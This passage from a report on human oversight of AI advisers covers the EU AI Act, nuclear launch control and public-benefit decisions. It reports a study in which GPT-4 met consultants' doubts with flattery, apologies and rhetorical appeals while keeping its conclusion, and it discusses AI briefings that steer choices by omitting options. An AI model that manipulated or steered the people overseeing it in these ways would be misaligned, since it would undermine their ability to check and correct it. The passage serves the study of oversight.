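Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

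Unlike paragraph 5.2 of the ISM Code and SOLAS regulation V/34-1, the article also mentions automation bias. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially if the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. This requirement is modest because people can worry about over-reliance and still miss an error, as the navigators in the Gothenburg simulator did. A developer might argue that a warning on the login screen meets it.

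Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and with "the necessary support". The ISM Code uses the same phrase for the support that masters must receive, and neither text defines it.

How much the overseer can learn without the AI depends on the job. A recruiter can read the applications, and a benefits officer can read the case file or call the claimant. But Article 14 does not require anyone to give them time to do this. An officer who handles 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the AI has summarized a 40-page file in half a page, the officer will probably spend most of that time on the summary.

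The Act comes closest to requiring independent evidence in its rule on remote biometric identification, which can match faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only one in 25. But they are looking at the same two pictures, which the software matched because the faces look alike, so both could wrongly confirm close to one in five.

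None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses described above, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

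According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. Those standards could still make Article 14 more demanding, for example by requiring developers to plant errors and measure how many the overseers catch.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

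The commitment is one sentence long and includes no definition of control and no means of verification. But Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits it with reducing concerns that major powers might automate the decision, and with showing that they could agree on the subject. The article suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could reaffirm the commitment when they met in May 2026, and perhaps go further. AsiaNews (2026) reported that the summit produced no concrete developments on AI.

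*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual US defence act for 2025 reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI laws, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. That wording protects the steps after the president has decided, but does not cover how the president comes to believe that an attack is under way. In the same section, Congress welcomes AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient.

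The Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised more broadly to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. An officer who passed on an AI's summary without checking it might satisfy even this promise. In October 2024 the Biden administration put an explicit prohibition on the subject in a national security memorandum, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He could not repeal Section 1638 the same way, because it is a statute.

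Congress is considering a stricter rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills that military personnel need to retain. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, while the Senate text was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

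### What a president could know without the AI

A president cannot observe a missile attack directly. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later, and other people report the results to the president. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so the president might have ten minutes or less to decide.

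Independent evidence has already prevented a mistake at this level. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches.

Some invented figures show how much the second source helps. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and an AI that would certainly detect one also reports a false attack on one day in 100,000. Even with so few false alarms, the AI's attack warnings would be false about ten times out of eleven. Now add a radar that would also detect a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently of the AI's errors. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises from 9% to 99%. But if the AI's report and the radar display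 draw on the same faulty data, the chance stays at 9%, and the president cannot tell from a briefing that combines them whether they are independent.

A president who acts on a false warning could start a nuclear war, so the president should demand the most evidence when the AI reports danger. A ship's master, by contrast, should usually heed a good adviser's warning even without seeing the danger, because slowing down does little harm. Designers also have to make the two sources independent years in advance, since nobody can add a radar to the warning system during those ten minutes.

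### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Most promises of a human final decision concern more ordinary matters, such as bail, benefits and child protection. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some preserve officials' discretion to depart from a machine's advice, and others require human involvement that is in some sense meaningful.

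He found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations have not reliably helped. He applied this criticism to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which already relied on overseers' power to override a system and their awareness that they might rely on it too much. The second flaw follows from the first. A policy that relies on a safeguard that does not work makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when something goes wrong.

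Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. A county that wanted a risk score for child-abuse calls would therefore have to test how its own call workers perform with the score, including on cases where the score was wrong.

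Research since then mostly supports his first point. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made poor decisions when they overrode their algorithm, though the workers at the child-abuse hotline did better. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also suggest that an official may be a poor safeguard against an algorithm's errors but still make better decisions with its help than without it.

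This creates a difficulty for Green's proposal. An agency that cannot prove its oversight works keeps its old procedure, even though that procedure may be worse and nobody has had to prove that it works. A fair test would compare an official using the algorithm with an official working alone and, where the law permits it, with the algorithm alone. A trial before adoption can also miss later changes, such as the radiologists' growing acceptance of the AI's findings in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues.

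Policy has moved only part of the way towards Green's position. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI, though some of the new state legislation also adds impact assessments and oversight structures within agencies. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which draws on a workshop of advocates, officials and legal and technical experts, calls for "encircling" public-benefits AI with human oversight. In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures before they first use a high-risk system, but a description does not show that the measures work.

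The IMO's code for autonomous ships is closer to Green's idea than most of these rules, because approval includes testing the system with its remote operators. Decisions about ships are also easier to test. An instructor can simulate a tanker and know for certain whether the officer should have turned, but experts may disagree about whether a particular child should have stayed at home.

### How soon a mistake shows

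The comparison with ships is weakest where the decision-maker has no second source of information and learns of mistakes late or never. This depends more on the decision than on the profession, since a ship's master choosing an ocean route already faces both conditions to some degree.

| Decision-maker | Evidence apart from the AI | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Master meeting a ferry in clear weather | The window, the radar, a lookout | Within minutes |
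| Master choosing an ocean route | Public forecasts, the condition of the ship | Within days, though the other route remains unknown |
| Official deciding a benefit claim | The file and the claimant, if there is time | Months later, if the claimant appeals |
| Minister reading an AI briefing | Perhaps only staff who used the same AI | Years later, or never |
| President told of an attack | Satellites and radars, through other people | Within half an hour, possibly after a launch |

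Late feedback is often one-sided as well. Suppose an official accepts 1,000 refusals that an AI recommends in a year, and 50 of them are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the official learns of only five mistakes, an apparent error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. If the AI also wrongly approved 50 claims, the official will probably hear of none of them, because people whose claims are approved have no reason to appeal. The official may then reasonably conclude that the AI is very reliable and that its few errors are all wrongful refusals.

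An agency can create the feedback that its officials lack. An agency with 100 officials could have a colleague decide one in every 50 refusals again from the original file, without seeing the AI's recommendation. These reviews would cover 2,000 cases a year and should include about 100 of the errors. No official could get this feedback alone, which is a good argument for Green's view that the institution should have to show that oversight works. Sampling can't be used for a minister's decision on a new tax or a treaty, because that decision happens only once.

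### An adviser that argues back

Unlike a radar, a language model replies when a user doubts it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output, and classified the rhetoric in its replies. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were presumably the ones who tried to check.

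GPT-4 first defended its original conclusion with more statistics and information. When a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. When questioned again, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. It might concede an error but present it as minor, or tell consultants that they had failed to supply the data.

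This could undermine the remedy of asking an adviser for reasons. Asking a pilot works because the ship's master can compare the answer with the ship's movement. A consultant who asks an AI for reasons inside the chat gets only more text from the source being checked, and that text may feel like additional evidence.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes further than the study supports in concluding that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". Downes, a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it did not, consultants who adopted the model's view may not have made worse decisions. Walsh also gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. The study is good evidence of how one older model replied to doubt, but weaker evidence that its replies made decisions worse.

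Advisers are sometimes right to stand their ground. El Faro's junior officers might have helped their captain by doing so. An adviser that gives way whenever a senior person objects is useless when that person is wrong. But if an adviser defends wrong answers as firmly as right ones, the person deciding can't use its firmness to judge whether it is right.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and defends 95% of its right answers when someone challenges them. If it also defends 90% of its wrong answers, an official who hears a defence should raise their estimate that the model is right only from 80% to 81%. If it defends 30% of its wrong answers, the estimate should rise to 93%. A company can measure how often a model defends right and wrong answers before buying the system, by challenging a few hundred answers that the company already knows to be right or wrong.

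According to Walsh, employees can learn to recognise the tactics, ask the model for neutral language and check facts outside the chat, and organisations can run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. Checking facts outside the chat is more dependable than using a judge agent, because a judge agent that reads the same documents does not provide independent evidence.

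### Control over the options

An adviser can also influence a decision without arguing, by choosing which options the human considers. Suppose a minister would rate three policies at 10, 7 and 2, and the AI's briefing leaves out the first. The minister compares the other two carefully and picks the one rated 7. Every sentence in the briefing may be true, and the minister feels free and has not had to overrule the adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the adviser holds much of the real authority. A ship's master who is shown three routes can look at the chart and find a fourth, but the minister may have no similar way to find the missing policy.

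*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examined a related limit, on what AI systems will recommend at all. Developers train a model towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. An organisation that buys the model can change its instructions but not this training. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a riskier one that served the company's interests. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it, or stop and find the source.

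Park ran each dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal means a model normally favoured the cautious option but chose the riskier one more than half the time under pressure. Park used Meta's Llama as a control because he could test it before and after alignment.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
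|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Part of the difference comes from where the models started. If *p* is the share of neutral runs in which a model recommends caution, the shift needed to make both options equally likely is

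−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]

on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. This is 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.51 when it is 0.9 and 1.61 when it is 0.99. A model that is almost always cautious must therefore move about three times as far as one that is cautious nine times in ten. For the aligned Llama, pressure reversed two of the four dilemmas that needed the smallest shift and none of the nine that needed the largest.

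In a second experiment, Llama ranked the interests of five groups in eight business decisions. Before alignment, it put shareholders first in 69% of runs and customers first in 8%. After alignment, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings were about as lopsided as before, but they favoured different groups. A manager who did not know this might mistake the model's ranking for a neutral one, much as a ship's master might mistake a charterer's fuel preference for navigational advice.

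Park tested only models and put both options in the prompt, so the experiments cannot show how many options a manager would think of or which one a manager would choose. The two commercial models were small ones from 2025. The rigidity also may not be a fault. An adviser that still recommends stopping the factory when the company is short of money shows the firmness that SOLAS is meant to encourage in a master under pressure from a charterer. But it would be harmful if the riskier choice were right, as it might be when two people are in the water and someone has to decide whether to launch a boat.

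Park recommends testing a model on such dilemmas before relying on it, and again after every update. The GPT and Claude models differed most where third parties' interests were at stake, with reversals in 78% of cases for GPT and 11% for Claude. Consulting systems from two developers could therefore reveal a choice that one system would conceal. Officials can also take the simpler precaution of writing down the options they can think of before they open the briefing. They will miss some that the AI would have found, but they will notice if the briefing leaves out one of theirs.

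A president with ten minutes cannot do this and has to choose among options that planners prepared long before. Liang points out that the Senate committee's draft would keep AI out of the decision to launch but, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would not ban it from nuclear targeting. Under the draft, AI could therefore help prepare every option the president is given.
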